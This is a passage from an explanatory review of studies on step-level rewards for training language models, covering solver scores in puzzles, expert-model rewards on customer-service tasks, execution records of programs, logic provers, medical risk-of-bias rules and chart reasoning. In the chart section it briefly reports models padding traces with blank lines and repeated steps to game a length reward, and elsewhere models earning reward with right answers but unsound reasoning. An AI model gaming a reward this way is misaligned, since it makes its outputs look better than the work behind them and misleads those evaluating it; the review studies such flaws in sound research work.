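These improvements are much larger than those in the other study. On harder puzzles, with more boxes, mines or vehicles, the solver score raised success by about half. This is good evidence that the improvements carry over to harder puzzles, although the rules stayed the same.

The ALFWorld average is less convincing because most of the difference comes from models trained on Rush Hour, which completed 41.4% of chores with the solver score and 18.6% without it. Models trained on Sokoban did about equally well with and without it (38.4% and 37.3%), and those trained on Minesweeper did slightly worse with it (33.9% compared with 35.2%). GSPO, another method that rewards only wins, reached 40.0% after training on Rush Hour, so the gap may be mainly due to DAPO failing badly with that one game. On WebShop, the solver score improved on DAPO by about six points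 whichever game the model had trained on.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the WebShop result with a request for a walnut table. The untrained model bought a brown one. The model trained on Sokoban rejected its first find, searched again and selected walnut before buying. The researchers say this is consistent with planning habits learned from the puzzle, but one example can't establish that. In the same trace, the model wrongly concluded that selecting walnut had had no effect, and it bought the table only as the best available option. It made the right decisions despite explaining them partly incorrectly, and the solver score had not rewarded it for better explanations.

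### When the solver is wrong

In the October version of the first study, Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the solver's labels need to be correct by corrupting them. The success rate fell from 28.4% to 14.6% in one corrupted condition and 16.8% in the other. The model still received a reward on every move, so frequent feedback alone can't explain the results with correct labels.

A weaker solver had an even worse effect in the May version. With 100 simulations per move instead of 10,000, the tic-tac-toe model played worse than it had before training, scoring −0.48 when moving first and −0.52 when moving second. Its average on the seven general benchmarks also fell, from 60.92 to 58.48. With 1,000 simulations, most of the benefit returned.

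Yuan and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the method, errors distort an update by at most an amount proportional to the share of moves that the solver labels wrongly. They caution that this says nothing so simple about final performance. A solver that is wrong 10% of the time might do little harm if its errors are scattered, or a lot if they consistently favour one bad habit. (Errors in checkers generally are a subject for the section on obstacles.)

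An approximate solver can still be useful. For Rush Hour, Wang and colleagues replaced the exact solver with a small neural network trained, without the solver's distances, to estimate the value of positions. The language model did only slightly worse than with the exact solver and better than all the baselines. This may be because the solver score was a small addition to the reward for winning, whereas the tic-tac-toe model had no other reward to correct a bad label. The weight given to the solver score mattered even when the solver was exact. When the researchers set it too high in Sokoban, success rose quickly at first and then declined.

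### An expert model in place of a solver

Most useful tasks have no exact solver, so Yuan and colleagues tried using a stronger language model instead. They used customer-service tasks from *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), in which a model talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to solve the customer's problem. At each point in a conversation, the stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, proposed three next actions. The student earned +1 for an action that matched any of them, 0 for another valid action and −1 for an invalid one. A program checked whether tool commands matched exactly, and another language model judged whether messages to the customer meant the same thing.

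The expert also had information that the student lacked, including the customer's hidden circumstances, the grading criteria and the actions that would resolve the case. This makes its suggestions more reliable, but the expert may also act on facts that the customer hasn't mentioned yet, and the student can then earn the full reward only by guessing. The student also earns nothing for a good action that the expert didn't propose. To limit the expert's errors, the researchers trained only on tasks that the expert had solved in all four attempts, which left 27 airline tasks and 61 retail tasks.

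They tested transfer on 114 tasks in telecom, a domain absent from training, with mixed results. Unlike in the other domains, telecom customers also have to use tools, for instance to change a setting, so the model must guide someone else's actions. Barres and Dong found that models did significantly worse when they had to do this than when they controlled everything themselves. Matching an expert's actions in airline and retail conversations may give a model little practice at guiding a customer. The experiment therefore offers no clear evidence that rewards from an expert model improve performance in a new domain.

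Neither the solver studies nor the customer-service experiment trained a model to imitate the solver or the expert, so they can't show whether rewarding each move works better than copying good moves from the same source. That comparison matters most for the argument about synthetic rationales.

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, made that comparison in mathematics, though with a much cruder check. They started from about 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and split each solution into steps. The student saw the problem and the expert's steps so far, reasoned in its own words, and then wrote the next step. The reward depended only on how closely the text of this step resembled the expert's:

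similarity = 2M / T

M is the number of matching characters, counted in unbroken stretches that occur in the same order in both texts, and T is the combined length of the texts. If the expert's step is "3 × 4 = 12", the false step "3 × 4 = 14" scores 0.9, while the true step "4 × 3 = 12" scores 0.8 because its numbers are in a different order. The reward measures how closely a step's text matches the expert's, regardless of whether the step is true, and like the solvers it doesn't take the student's reasoning into account.

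The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and averaged seven scores on competition and university-level mathematics:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Imitating the expert's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Imitating the expert's solutions | 16.3 |
| Answer-only reward | 24.5 |
| Answer-only reward, starting from partial expert solutions | 26.6 |
| Similarity reward for the whole solution | 25.9 |
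| Similarity reward for each step | 26.9 |
| Similarity reward for each step, then answer-only reward | 28.3 |

Deng and colleagues report an average of 27.6 for the step-by-step reward, but their seven individual scores average 26.9. Imitating the expert's solutions made the model much worse, while rewarding resemblance to the same solutions made it slightly better. This is evidence that how a model learns from an expert can matter even when the expert's steps are the same. One reason may be that the rewarded model could reason in its own words, while the imitating models had to reproduce text written by a much larger model.

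The table is weaker evidence that step rewards are necessary. Answer-only reward did almost as well when the model started from partly finished expert solutions, at first near the end and then from progressively earlier points. Both methods let the model practise from the middle of a good solution, which could account for much of the benefit.

The same approach helped a 7-billion-parameter coding model repair software. The researchers rewarded it for commands that resembled those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without scoring the reasoning that came before them. It fixed 8.6% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 4.2% for a model trained by imitation from the same base. But the imitation model learned from a different set of examples, so only the mathematics experiment compares the two methods on the same data.

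## Program execution: imitating rationales built from true traces

When a model gains little from imitating synthetic rationales, the cause could be false steps in the rationales or the imitation itself. Researchers can use computer programs to separate these causes, because running a program can produce a full log of what it did, and a rationale written from that log can be true at every step. They can train a model to imitate such rationales, or reward it for predicting the logged values. Programmers usually call the log an execution trace, but *execution record* avoids confusion with the text a model writes.

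### A loop and its record

This five-line Python program finds the largest square among three numbers:

```
best = 0
for n in [18, 17, 13]:
    square = n * n
    best = max(best, square)
print(best)
```

A debugging tool can log the variables each time the loop runs:

| Pass through the loop | n | square | best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 18 | 324 | 324 |
| 2 | 17 | 289 | 324 |
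| 3 | 13 | 169 | 324 |

A rationale written from this record might read: "The best square starts at 0. The square of 18 is 324, so the best is now 324. The square of 17 is 289, which is smaller, so the best stays at 324. The square of 13 is 169, which is smaller too. The program prints 324."

A model working from the code alone might write the same text but give the square of 17 as 279. Its answer would still be right, because 279 is also smaller than 324. A filter that checks only answers, like the one in *STaR*, would keep both rationales.

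### Rewriting the record as prose

In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) built about 15,000 rationales from execution records. They started with Python programs for logic puzzles, mathematics and scientific computing, each paired with a question written by a language model. A tool called Snoop logged the lines that ran, the function calls and every change to a variable. The researchers dropped programs that used random numbers, ran for more than five seconds or produced records longer than 300 lines.

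Qwen3-32B then turned each record into prose. The prompt told it to use the exact values in the record, write no code, and pretend that it was tracing the program unaided. The model can reintroduce errors at this step by miscopying a value or misdescribing what happened. OpenAI's o3 checked 200 samples for mistakes and judged 91.5% of the rewritten rationales correct. When Qwen3-32B traced the code without a record, 73.0% of its rationales were correct. In one of these unaided rationales, the model miswrote a permutation of the letters "hrf" but still listed all six correctly in its answer, much like the slip with 279.

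The main baseline was training on unaided rationales, following an earlier method called CodeI/O. Jung and colleagues also trained models on the raw records. The table gives accuracy on coding questions from the LiveBench benchmark and the average over six other tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

| Data imitated | Qwen3-4B: coding | Qwen3-4B: other tests | Qwen3-8B: coding | Qwen3-8B: other tests |
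|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 58.9 | 45.8 | 60.3 |
| Raw records | 8.3 | 41.1 | 33.5 | 43.1 |
| Unaided rationales | 39.3 | 59.9 | 37.1 | 61.4 |
| Rewritten records | 44.5 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 62.1 |

Models trained on rewritten records scored higher than those trained on unaided rationales in every column, but outside coding the lead was only about one point. Even that lead may not come from truer steps, because the models trained on rewritten records also wrote shorter traces, and a response that stops at the length limit often has no answer. On LiveBench, the smaller model hit its limit 72 times after training on rewritten records, 91 times after training on unaided rationales, and 123 times before any training.

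Training on the raw records did the most damage, although they were the most accurate data. The smaller model's score on LiveBench mathematics fell from 59.5% to 3.1%. Its score on MATH500, another mathematics test, fell by less than two points, so it had probably kept its mathematical ability. The unfamiliar format may have disrupted how it answered certain kinds of question. True but formulaic text had also been poor training material for chess and multi-hop questions.

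### Checking a narration against the record

In *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used the execution record to filter narrations. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct narrated each program's execution unaided and listed the successive values of the variables in question. The researchers used a program to compare this list with the logged values and discarded narrations that didn't match. They sampled five narrations per problem to make a match more likely on hard problems. The resulting dataset, TracePile, has 2.6 million examples.

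For mathematical programs, which supply 45% of the examples, this filter checks only the final result. For other programs, it checks the listed values but not the prose around them. If the question about the loop above concerned only *best*, a narration containing 279 would pass. One of the paper's samples narrates a program that tries to count up to a person's name. Python would stop there with an error, but the narration continues as if the loop had run.

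Chen and colleagues compared TracePile with other data by training a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on each collection and then on general instructions. The tests included GSM8K and MATH, which cover mathematics, and Zebra Logic, a set of puzzles about who owns what.

| Data used first | GSM8K | MATH | Predicting program outputs | Zebra Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 45.0 | 29.8 | 9.2 |
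| Ordinary mathematical solutions | 82.1 | 51.1 | 17.4 | 6.6 |
| CodeI/O | 79.3 | 39.8 | 17.6 | 8.6 |
| TracePile | 80.8 | 50.8 | 35.5 | 10.8 |

The TracePile paper reports that TracePile beat all the baselines, but training on ordinary solutions gave slightly better results on both mathematics tests. TracePile's clearest lead was in predicting program outputs, which is close to what it trains models to do.

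Transfer from other kinds of code also explains little of the gain in mathematics. Training on TracePile raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over eleven mathematics tests from 60.0 to 62.4, but only to 60.6 when the mathematical programs were left out. Transfer looks stronger when the new task resembles following a variable. On a test of working out who ends up with what after people swap objects, a Qwen2.5 model improved from 68.4% to 87.6%, though this comparison didn't control for the large amount of extra training.

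Adding execution records to training data doesn't always help. In *Do Code Semantics Help?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters on bug-repair examples with records added in five formats. Accuracy at predicting a function's output changed by −2.4 to +4.0 points, and no format was consistently best. The records served partly as input rather than as output the models learned to write, so this isn't a clean test of imitation.

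Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) reported much better results in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* with rationales that directly taught models to trace code. They rewrote execution records into a pool of about 80 million descriptions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model predicted the outputs of short functions correctly 75.5% of the time when its training data included these descriptions, and 48.5% when it didn't. The researchers then trained both versions with reinforcement learning to predict the outputs of harder programs, rewarding only correct answers. The version trained on the descriptions kept a smaller advantage, scoring 79.7% compared with 75.7% on one set of competition problems. Imitating true rationales can therefore be useful preparation for reinforcement learning, as it was on the algorithmic puzzles.

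### Rewarding predicted values

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, rewarded a student model for predicting what a program does at intermediate steps. A language model first inserts print statements into the program, and running it gives the true output of each one. The student reasons briefly before each print statement and then predicts its output, which must match exactly. The print predictions are worth 1 point in total, and the final answer is worth another.

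Each prediction also gets its own advantage:

advantage = group score + 0.3 × r × (1 + share of later predictions that are right)

r is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The group score is the usual GRPO advantage, including the division by the standard deviation, computed separately for each print. Suppose a program for the pens problem prints 12 and then 10. Traces A and C correctly predict 12, while B and D predict 14. A's prediction gets an advantage of 1.6 because its next value is also right, C's gets 1.3, and B's and D's each get −1. In *DeepSeekMath*, the step credit was zero for both C's true first line and D's false one.

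Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to compare this reward directly with imitating execution records. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning in the imitated rationales, and the values came from the Python interpreter.

| Training | Outputs of short functions | Outputs of competition programs | Values of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 77.0 | 73.0 | 58.2 |
| Step and answer rewards, no imitation | 82.0 | 79.0 | 64.1 |
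| Imitation, then answer-only reward | 88.0 | 84.5 | 69.1 |
| Imitation, then step and answer rewards | 91.6 | 88.4 | 82.3 |

Rewarding predictions worked better than imitating records, and doing both worked better still. But answer-only reward after imitation achieved about three quarters of the improvement in predicting outputs. The step reward mattered most for the values of variables, which it directly trains. It also raised the share of correct predictions at the print statements from 66.3% to 80.7%. (The paper gives the answer-only model's accuracy on short functions as 88.0% in one place and 84.5% in another, so the step reward's advantage there could be 3.6 or 7.1 points.)

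A flawed trace can still earn most of the reward. In one of the paper's examples, the model gets three of six printed values wrong, including the value the function returns, but still gives the right final answer. It earns 1.48 points out of 2 because the reward does not require the answer to match the trace.

Most of the benefit also seems to depend on writing the values down. On a benchmark of short functions, the model scored 91.1% with print statements in the test programs and 84.8% when it had to answer directly, without them. CodeReasoner, an earlier model rewarded only for answers, scored 86.0%. The print statements may themselves help by dividing the problem into parts.

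To keep traces short, Wang and colleagues allow no print statements inside loops. In the example with three squares, they could print *square* only after the loop, when it is 169, so the false 279 would go unnoticed. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, avoid this problem by asking about particular moments, such as the value of *square* after line 3 runs for the second time. They also ask which line runs next. The reward is

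R = 2 × (0.5 × output + 0.5 × share of questions answered correctly)

where "output" is 1 if the model predicts the program's output and 0 otherwise. The reward depends on the answers to these questions and leaves the reasoning before them unchecked.

Tang and colleagues compared this with answer-only reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, after the same round of imitation. The average over seven measures rose from 76.3 to 80.8. More than 90% of the gain came from two measures, predicting the values of variables and predicting the next line to run, which closely match the training questions. Predicting final outputs improved by one or two points, but working backwards from an output to an input fell from 84.3% to 81.0%.

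Training on questions about execution transferred somewhat to writing programs. The researchers gave both models the same further training, with rewards for passing tests. The model that had learned from execution questions then averaged 57.1 on code-writing benchmarks, compared with 54.9 for the other. Writing code is a different task from answering those questions, but a gain of about two points could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

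### The same records for imitation and reward

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, used the same set of programs for imitation and reinforcement learning, and tested the models mostly on tasks without code. They took problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and rewrote them as everyday stories. They ran a correct solution to each problem to get the intermediate values, and Qwen3.5-27B wrote rationales from these values. In reinforcement learning, the step reward was the fraction of the values that the model being trained got right.

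The table averages five benchmarks of science, general knowledge, reading and reasoning. It leaves out the researchers' own test, which resembles the training data.

| Model | Before training | Imitation | Answer-only reward | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 65.2 | 65.0 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 65.1 | 66.2 | 67.4 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 49.4 | 53.3 | 51.6 | not tested |

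Imitating rationales built from execution traces did as well as answer-only reward on one model, better on another and worse on the third. In the multi-hop experiment, by contrast, reward transferred better than imitation. The difference may be due to more natural rationales or to the amount of data, since imitation used about 114,000 examples and reinforcement learning used about 10,000 questions.

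The step reward improved on answer-only reward by 1.2 points on the one model where Zhang and colleagues tried it. Almost all of this gain came from one test of graduate-level science, where accuracy rose from 42.6% to 48.5%. Training with rewards from two learned judges gave average scores of 64.9 and 65.7, both lower than with answer-only reward. These judges were built for mathematics, so they may have been poorly suited to the stories.

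Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on Jung's kind of data, and its accuracy on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, fell from 76.0% to 66.9%. Jung and colleagues had reported a rise from 75.5% to 81.4%. Differences in training or testing may explain the conflicting results. Zhang's paper gives identical scores for Chen's method and for unaltered contest problems, probably because of a copying error, so the scores don't show whether Chen's method works.

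Training on correct rationales can therefore provide some of the benefits of step rewards, and it is simpler because the model doesn't have to generate and score its own attempts. But it can substitute for step rewards only where they are also possible, because the record used to build a true rationale could also be used to check the model's own steps.

### Problems without a program

All these methods need a program that solves the problem. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Chen and colleagues doubt that their approach suits questions that depend on common sense or world knowledge. The methods can't be applied to a question such as whether a legal argument is persuasive, because no program can answer it.

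Even when a program exists, its record shows only what the program did. Code for the pens problem could multiply 3 by 4 and then subtract the number of boxes instead of the 2 pens removed. The record would accurately describe what the code did, but the rationale would still be wrong. Language models wrote the questions in Jung's data and the stories in Zhang's, so a mismatch between a question and its program could produce this kind of error.

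Long program runs are another difficulty. Chen and colleagues discarded narrations longer than 8,000 tokens, and Wang and colleagues discarded programs that printed more than ten lines. These limits exclude most software that people use.

If a program is available when the model is in use, running it is usually more reliable than asking the model to predict the result. Prediction is more useful when running the code is slow or impractical. Maimon and colleagues cite a benchmark of machine-learning tasks on which a run can take nine hours. *ANTE* (2026) applies prediction to coding agents, which forecast whether a command or test will succeed and are then graded against the actual outcome.

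## Logic proofs, medical trial assessments and charts: three kinds of step check

Running a program yields the correct value at every step. Arguments in ordinary sentences, medical trials and chart images provide no such record, so researchers need another way to check steps. Three groups call their step rewards verifiable, but the rewards measure different things. In a logic experiment, a step passes if it follows from the statements it cites. In a medical experiment, a step must agree with a larger model's reading of the trial. In chart reasoning, the reward depends partly on how closely a step's wording resembles a reference trace.

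### Logic: does each step follow?

In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ProverQA, a dataset of computer-generated logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to decide whether a statement is true from a set of facts and rules, a few of them irrelevant. The dataset includes a formal version of every sentence, and the researchers put these versions in the prompt.

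The model reasons in prose and then writes a summary that a program can read. Each step in the summary has a name, a list of up to four premises or earlier steps it relies on, one conclusion in formal logic, and the name of the logical rule used. The last step must state one of the answer options.

A *prover*, a program that searches for formal proofs, then tries to derive each conclusion from the statements that the step cites. If it succeeds, the conclusion must be true whenever those statements are. Suppose a puzzle has these premises:

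- h1: Every nurse has a badge.
- h2: Everyone with a badge can enter the lab.
- h3: Omar has a badge.

The question is whether Omar can enter the lab, and a model answers yes with this summary:

| Step | Relies on | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | h1, h3 | Omar is a nurse | No |
| s2 | h1, s1 | Omar has a badge | Yes |
| s3 | h2, s2 | Omar can enter the lab | Yes |

The answer is right, but s1 is a fallacy because Omar could be a porter with a badge. The prover still accepts s2 because it uses s1 as a premise.

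Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by giving full reward only when every step passes:

- 1.0 for a right answer with every step proved
- 0.3 for a right answer with at least one unproved step
- 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format
- 0 for anything else

The trace about Omar earns 0.3, while one that goes straight from h2 and h3 to the answer earns 1. Answer-only reward would give both traces 1. Requiring every step to be valid also prevents wrong answers if the premises are consistent, whereas in chemistry, traces passed all their checks and still ended in the wrong molecule. The reward is coarse, though, because a trace with one bad step out of ten earns the same 0.3 as a trace with ten bad steps.

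The table gives results on ProverQA's hard puzzles and on 128 extra puzzles that are harder than any in training. A response counts as sound if its answer is right and another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, finds no flaw in the reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Hard: right answer | Hard: sound | Extra: right answer | Extra: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only reward | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
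| Checked steps | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

Before training, the model got 46.0% of the hard puzzles right, with sound reasoning on 9.0%. Rewarding only the final answer doubled its accuracy but left most of its reasoning unsound. In one trace, the model established that a man called Alvaro was facing adversity and either staying motivated or pursuing his goals, then concluded that he had overcome the challenge. This conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, though it might be a reasonable guess about a real person.

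Checking the steps more than tripled soundness on the hard puzzles. It also raised accuracy on the extra puzzles by 5 points, which is some evidence of transfer to harder problems. However, that gain is only about six puzzles, and the result comes from one training run.

A second experiment used puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The training puzzles had three to seven islanders. On puzzles with eight, step checks raised accuracy from 94.3% to 97.4% and soundness from 47.9% to 80.9%.

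These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward. Chen and colleagues did not test the structured format with answer-only reward, and requiring a model to cite its premises may alone improve its reasoning. Their sample prompts also suggest that the answer-only model was given only the ordinary sentences, although the main text describes its prompt as formal.

The soundness figures depend on a language model's judgement, which the researchers checked by reading ten traces from each method. They agreed with nearly all of its verdicts and found it slightly too strict. Even so, five of the ten traces from the step-checked model contained an invalid deduction. Some of these errors may have been in the prose, which the prover does not check.

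### From sentences to formulas

A prover also can't check whether a formula means the same as the original sentence. If someone translated "every nurse has a badge" backwards, as "everyone with a badge is a nurse", the prover would accept s1. ProverQA largely avoids this problem by supplying the formal premises and answer options. With an ordinary document, a person or a model would have to translate each sentence, and any mistake would affect the reward.

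*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), which also trains models on logic in ordinary language, used GPT-5.5 to cross-check the solver's judgements. This may catch mistranslations, but it makes the check rely partly on a language model again, and that model can make mistakes.

No translation is needed if the model works entirely in a formal language. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), the model writes proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics, and Lean's check of each step determines the reward. This requires a theorem already stated in formal language and a model that can write proofs.

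Chen and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model struggled to do this. When they asked it to follow its prose with a complete Lean proof, only 13.8% of responses to the hard puzzles and 4.4% of those to the extra puzzles earned full reward. The proofs that worked were often a single automatic command with little connection to the prose. The simpler format succeeds because the model only has to state each conclusion, while the prover finds the proof. (Researchers can also use provers to label steps for training learned judges, which the next section covers.)

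### Medical trials: fixed rules, but a model's reading of the evidence

Researchers who combine medical trials in a systematic review also judge each trial's *risk of bias*, which is how likely its design was to distort its results. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to make these judgements from the full text of trial reports. The judgements covered nine types of bias, each with three or four intermediate questions and a fixed set of possible answers.

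One type concerns how a trial assigned patients to treatments. A program goes through these rules in order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If the report doesn't describe how the trial randomised patients, the risk is moderate.
2. If the method was not random, the risk is high.
3. If someone could have predicted the next assignment, the risk is moderate.
4. If the groups probably differed at the start, the risk is high.
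5. Otherwise, the risk is low.

Suppose a trial gave the new treatment to every second patient. This isn't random, so the risk is high under rule 2. A model might wrongly call the method random and unpredictable but decide that the groups differed at the start. It would then reach the same judgement through rule 4, and with answer-only reward it would be rewarded as if its reasoning were correct.

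Pronesti and colleagues add a reward for each step:

R = sum over steps of (a × right question + b × right answer) + right final judgement

Each "right" term is 1 if the model's output matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and a and b are preset weights.

The comparison with the reference answers is exact, but a language model wrote those answers. Published guidelines determine which questions to ask and how the answers lead to a judgement, but answering a question such as whether a trial used a random method requires reading the report. Llama 3.1 405B read the reports and answered the questions after being told the human reviewers' final judgement and asked to justify it, so its answers could be rationalisations of a known result, like the rationales that *STaR* produced from hints. Two master's students checked 20 examples and found 96.7% of the answers correct. This is encouraging, though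 the sample is small.

The training data came from reviews by Cochrane, which is known for its strict methods. Two of the three tests also used Cochrane reviews, and the third used reviews from elsewhere. The table gives accuracy, then an F1 score that weights each risk level equally, however rare it is.

| Training | CochraneForest | RoBBR, Cochrane | RoBBR, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 / 31.6 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 36.4 / 34.5 |
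| Imitation | 45.1 / 36.9 | 38.6 / 32.4 | 38.3 / 31.9 |
| Answer-only reward | 81.5 / 70.2 | 63.1 / 58.0 | 56.8 / 45.1 |
| Step and answer rewards | 87.9 / 76.7 | 65.2 / 58.5 | 60.7 / 47.2 |

On the reviews from elsewhere, step rewards raised accuracy over answer-only rewards by 3.9 points with GRPO and 1.3 points with DAPO. The advantage seems to carry over to new sources, although the task is the same and the paper gives only one result per method. The model also became more accurate on these reviews than Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 52.5% when it didn't know the judgement in advance.

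Most of the improvement over imitation came from rewarding the final judgement. The model trained by imitation did surprisingly badly given that it had more than 3,000 training examples of this task, so its training settings may partly explain the result.

When trained with the step reward but no reward for the final judgement, the model reached only 40.2% on CochraneForest. This is odd, because the rules automatically turn correct answers into a judgement. The published results don't show whether the model did not learn to answer the questions correctly or did not follow the rules afterwards.

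Pronesti and colleagues measured how often the fully trained model followed the rules. Its judgement matched the one implied by its own answers in 89.5% of cases, compared with 50.7% for Llama 3.1 405B. They give no figure for the answer-only model, so it is unclear how much of this consistency came from the step reward.

The model trained with DAPO was consistent in 80.1% of cases and judged correctly in 79.2%, but it did both in only 69.4%, so about one in eight of its correct judgements contradicted its own answers. The figures for the GRPO model can't all be correct. If 75.0% of cases were both right and consistent and 10.5% were inconsistent, accuracy could be at most 85.5%, but it is given as 87.9%.

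The researchers also replaced the exact comparison with step scores from two learned judges. Accuracy on CochraneForest was 78.2% and 76.8%, lower than with answer-only reward. The paper's text calls these judges an improvement on answer-only training, but its results show the opposite.

### Charts: exact matches and similar wording

*Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025) trained small vision-language models to answer questions about charts. The main model, Qwen2.5VL-3B, has 3 billion parameters. Before answering, it identifies the chart type, writes out the underlying data as a table, and explains its reasoning in numbered steps.

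Existing datasets supplied the charts, questions and answers, but not reliable tables or explanations. A larger model, Qwen2.5VL-72B, was therefore given the correct answer for each example and generated a reference table, chart type and set of steps. People then removed faulty examples. A rewritten version of the paper, *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2026), adds that three researchers checked 1,000 examples and each rejected fewer than six.

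The reward compares each part of the response with a reference:

| Part of the response | Source of the reference | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Original dataset | Exact for words, with a small tolerance for numbers |
| Chart type | Larger model | Exact |
| Data table | Larger model | Share of headings and cells that match exactly |
| Reasoning steps | Larger model | Similarity of the text |

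Further rewards cover format and length. Early on, the length reward led models to pad their traces with blank lines or repeated steps, so the researchers introduced it more gradually and penalised the padding.

Even the table check depends on a model's reading of the chart. This matters most when a chart doesn't print its values, because the small model must then reproduce the larger model's estimate exactly, even though another estimate might be just as good.

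To compare the steps, an embedding model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings usually produce lists that point in similar directions. The score is

similarity = (1 + cos θ) / 2

where θ is the angle between the two lists. The first three steps are compared with the reference one by one, and the rest as a single block. Identical texts score 1, while unrelated texts, with a cosine near 0, still score about 0.5.

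Suppose the reference step is "the green line is at 21%". The false step "the green line is at 14%" differs by only one number, so it would probably score close to 1. A true step with different wording, such as "the table gives 21 for this group", might well score lower. Sinha and colleagues use this misreading to illustrate how other training methods fail. Their table check could catch it if the wrong number also appeared in the model's table, but the similarity score would hardly change.

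### Which part of the chart reward helped

The researchers tested the models on three chart collections used in training and three that were not. The unfamiliar collections contain irregular charts from real sources and harder questions. The table averages the accuracies within each group. The result for imitation followed by answer-only reward comes from the 2026 paper.

| Training | Familiar collections | Unfamiliar collections |
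|---|---|---|
| None, answering directly | 79.0 | 46.8 |
| None, writing a structured trace | 65.0 | 32.2 |
| Imitation | 78.2 | 44.8 |
| Imitation, then answer-only reward | 79.7 | 45.5 |
| Answer-only reward | 63.8 | 34.8 |
| Answer, chart type and table rewards | 74.0 | 48.2 |
| All rewards, including similarity | 80.3 | 50.0 |

The full reward beat imitation by 5.3 points on unfamiliar charts and 2.1 points on familiar ones. This is good evidence for transfer, because both methods learned from the same references. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the training on three different samples of data, the full reward led by an average of 5.7 points on one unfamiliar collection and 3.8 on another, well above the variation between runs.

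On unfamiliar charts, rewarding the chart type and table, which are compared exactly, added 13.4 points over answer-only reward. Rewarding similar steps added another 1.8. On familiar charts, rewarding similar steps added 6.3 points, mostly because of one collection of yes-or-no questions. For two other small models, its effect ranged from 0.2 to 8.9 points, depending on the model and the collection of unfamiliar charts.

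The reason the table reward helped is less clear. By the researchers' own measure, training made the tables less accurate on four of the five collections they examined. On EvoChart, one of the unfamiliar collections, the error rose from 0.99 to 1.22 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (nothing matches). The model may have learned to use its table better without reading the chart more accurately. It may also have laid out tables differently from the reference, and exact matching would count those differences as errors.

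The 2026 paper includes a more direct check of the steps. A program extracts the numbers from the model's first few steps and looks for each one in the reference table, allowing a 5% difference. On EvoChart, 31% of these numbers had no match before training, compared with 26% after imitation and 18% after training with the full reward. This suggests that the steps became better grounded.

Sinha and colleagues used this check only for evaluation, but it could also serve as a reward. The check would catch an invented 14%, but not a real 14% taken from the wrong line.

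### Rewarding resemblance

Like imitation, a similarity reward favours resemblance over truth, the problem step checks were meant to avoid. It can score a false step worded like the reference above a true one that takes another route (see the section on obstacles), and it passes on any mistakes in the reference. If a larger model writes the reference, the target is again a synthetic rationale. Sinha and colleagues partly acknowledge this in the 2026 paper. They say that the reasoning steps have no single correct version, and they rely on the exact comparisons for correctness.

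Rewarding similarity can still work better than imitation, as it did in Deng and colleagues' mathematics experiment. When an embedding model measures similarity, the small model loses little reward for expressing the same idea in different words. A reward for the right answer can also outweigh a poor match with the reference.

Kansal and Jha compared a similarity reward with one based on known facts. Besides their path reward for medical questions, they tried rewarding overlap with a trace by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

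similarity = number of words in both texts / number of words in either text

They found this less effective than the path reward and suggest that it encouraged the model to copy the reference's style. A full trace contains connecting phrases and stylistic habits as well as the entity names that the path reward counts, so a model can raise its similarity score by matching these phrases and habits without using more of the relevant facts.

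Two other methods limit how much reward a model can earn for resembling a reference. *ARCHER* (2026) rewards a trace for using the same kinds of actions and operations as a reference, but gives this reward less weight than its others. It also counts this reward only if the answer is right or the model has used its tools well enough.

*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) replaces the expert's trace with one of the model's own successful attempts at the same task. Steps in a failed attempt earn credit if they closely resemble steps in the successful one, and each step in the successful attempt can give credit only once. The model is capable of writing this reference, and the reference led to success, but that doesn't guarantee that every step was right, as trace B of the pens problem showed.

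## Mathematics in prose: learned judges where no exact checker exists

The prover in the logic experiment could test each step because the puzzles came with a formal version of every sentence. Mathematics in ordinary prose rarely has one. A proof might read, "We may assume that n is odd, since the even case is similar." Checking this step requires knowing what n stands for, what the proof must establish about it, and how the argument for even n would go, and no fixed rule can work these out from the sentence.

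A program can check the arithmetic in a word problem, as in the GSM8K experiment, but it usually can't check whether that arithmetic is what the problem requires. Researchers have therefore turned to learned judges.

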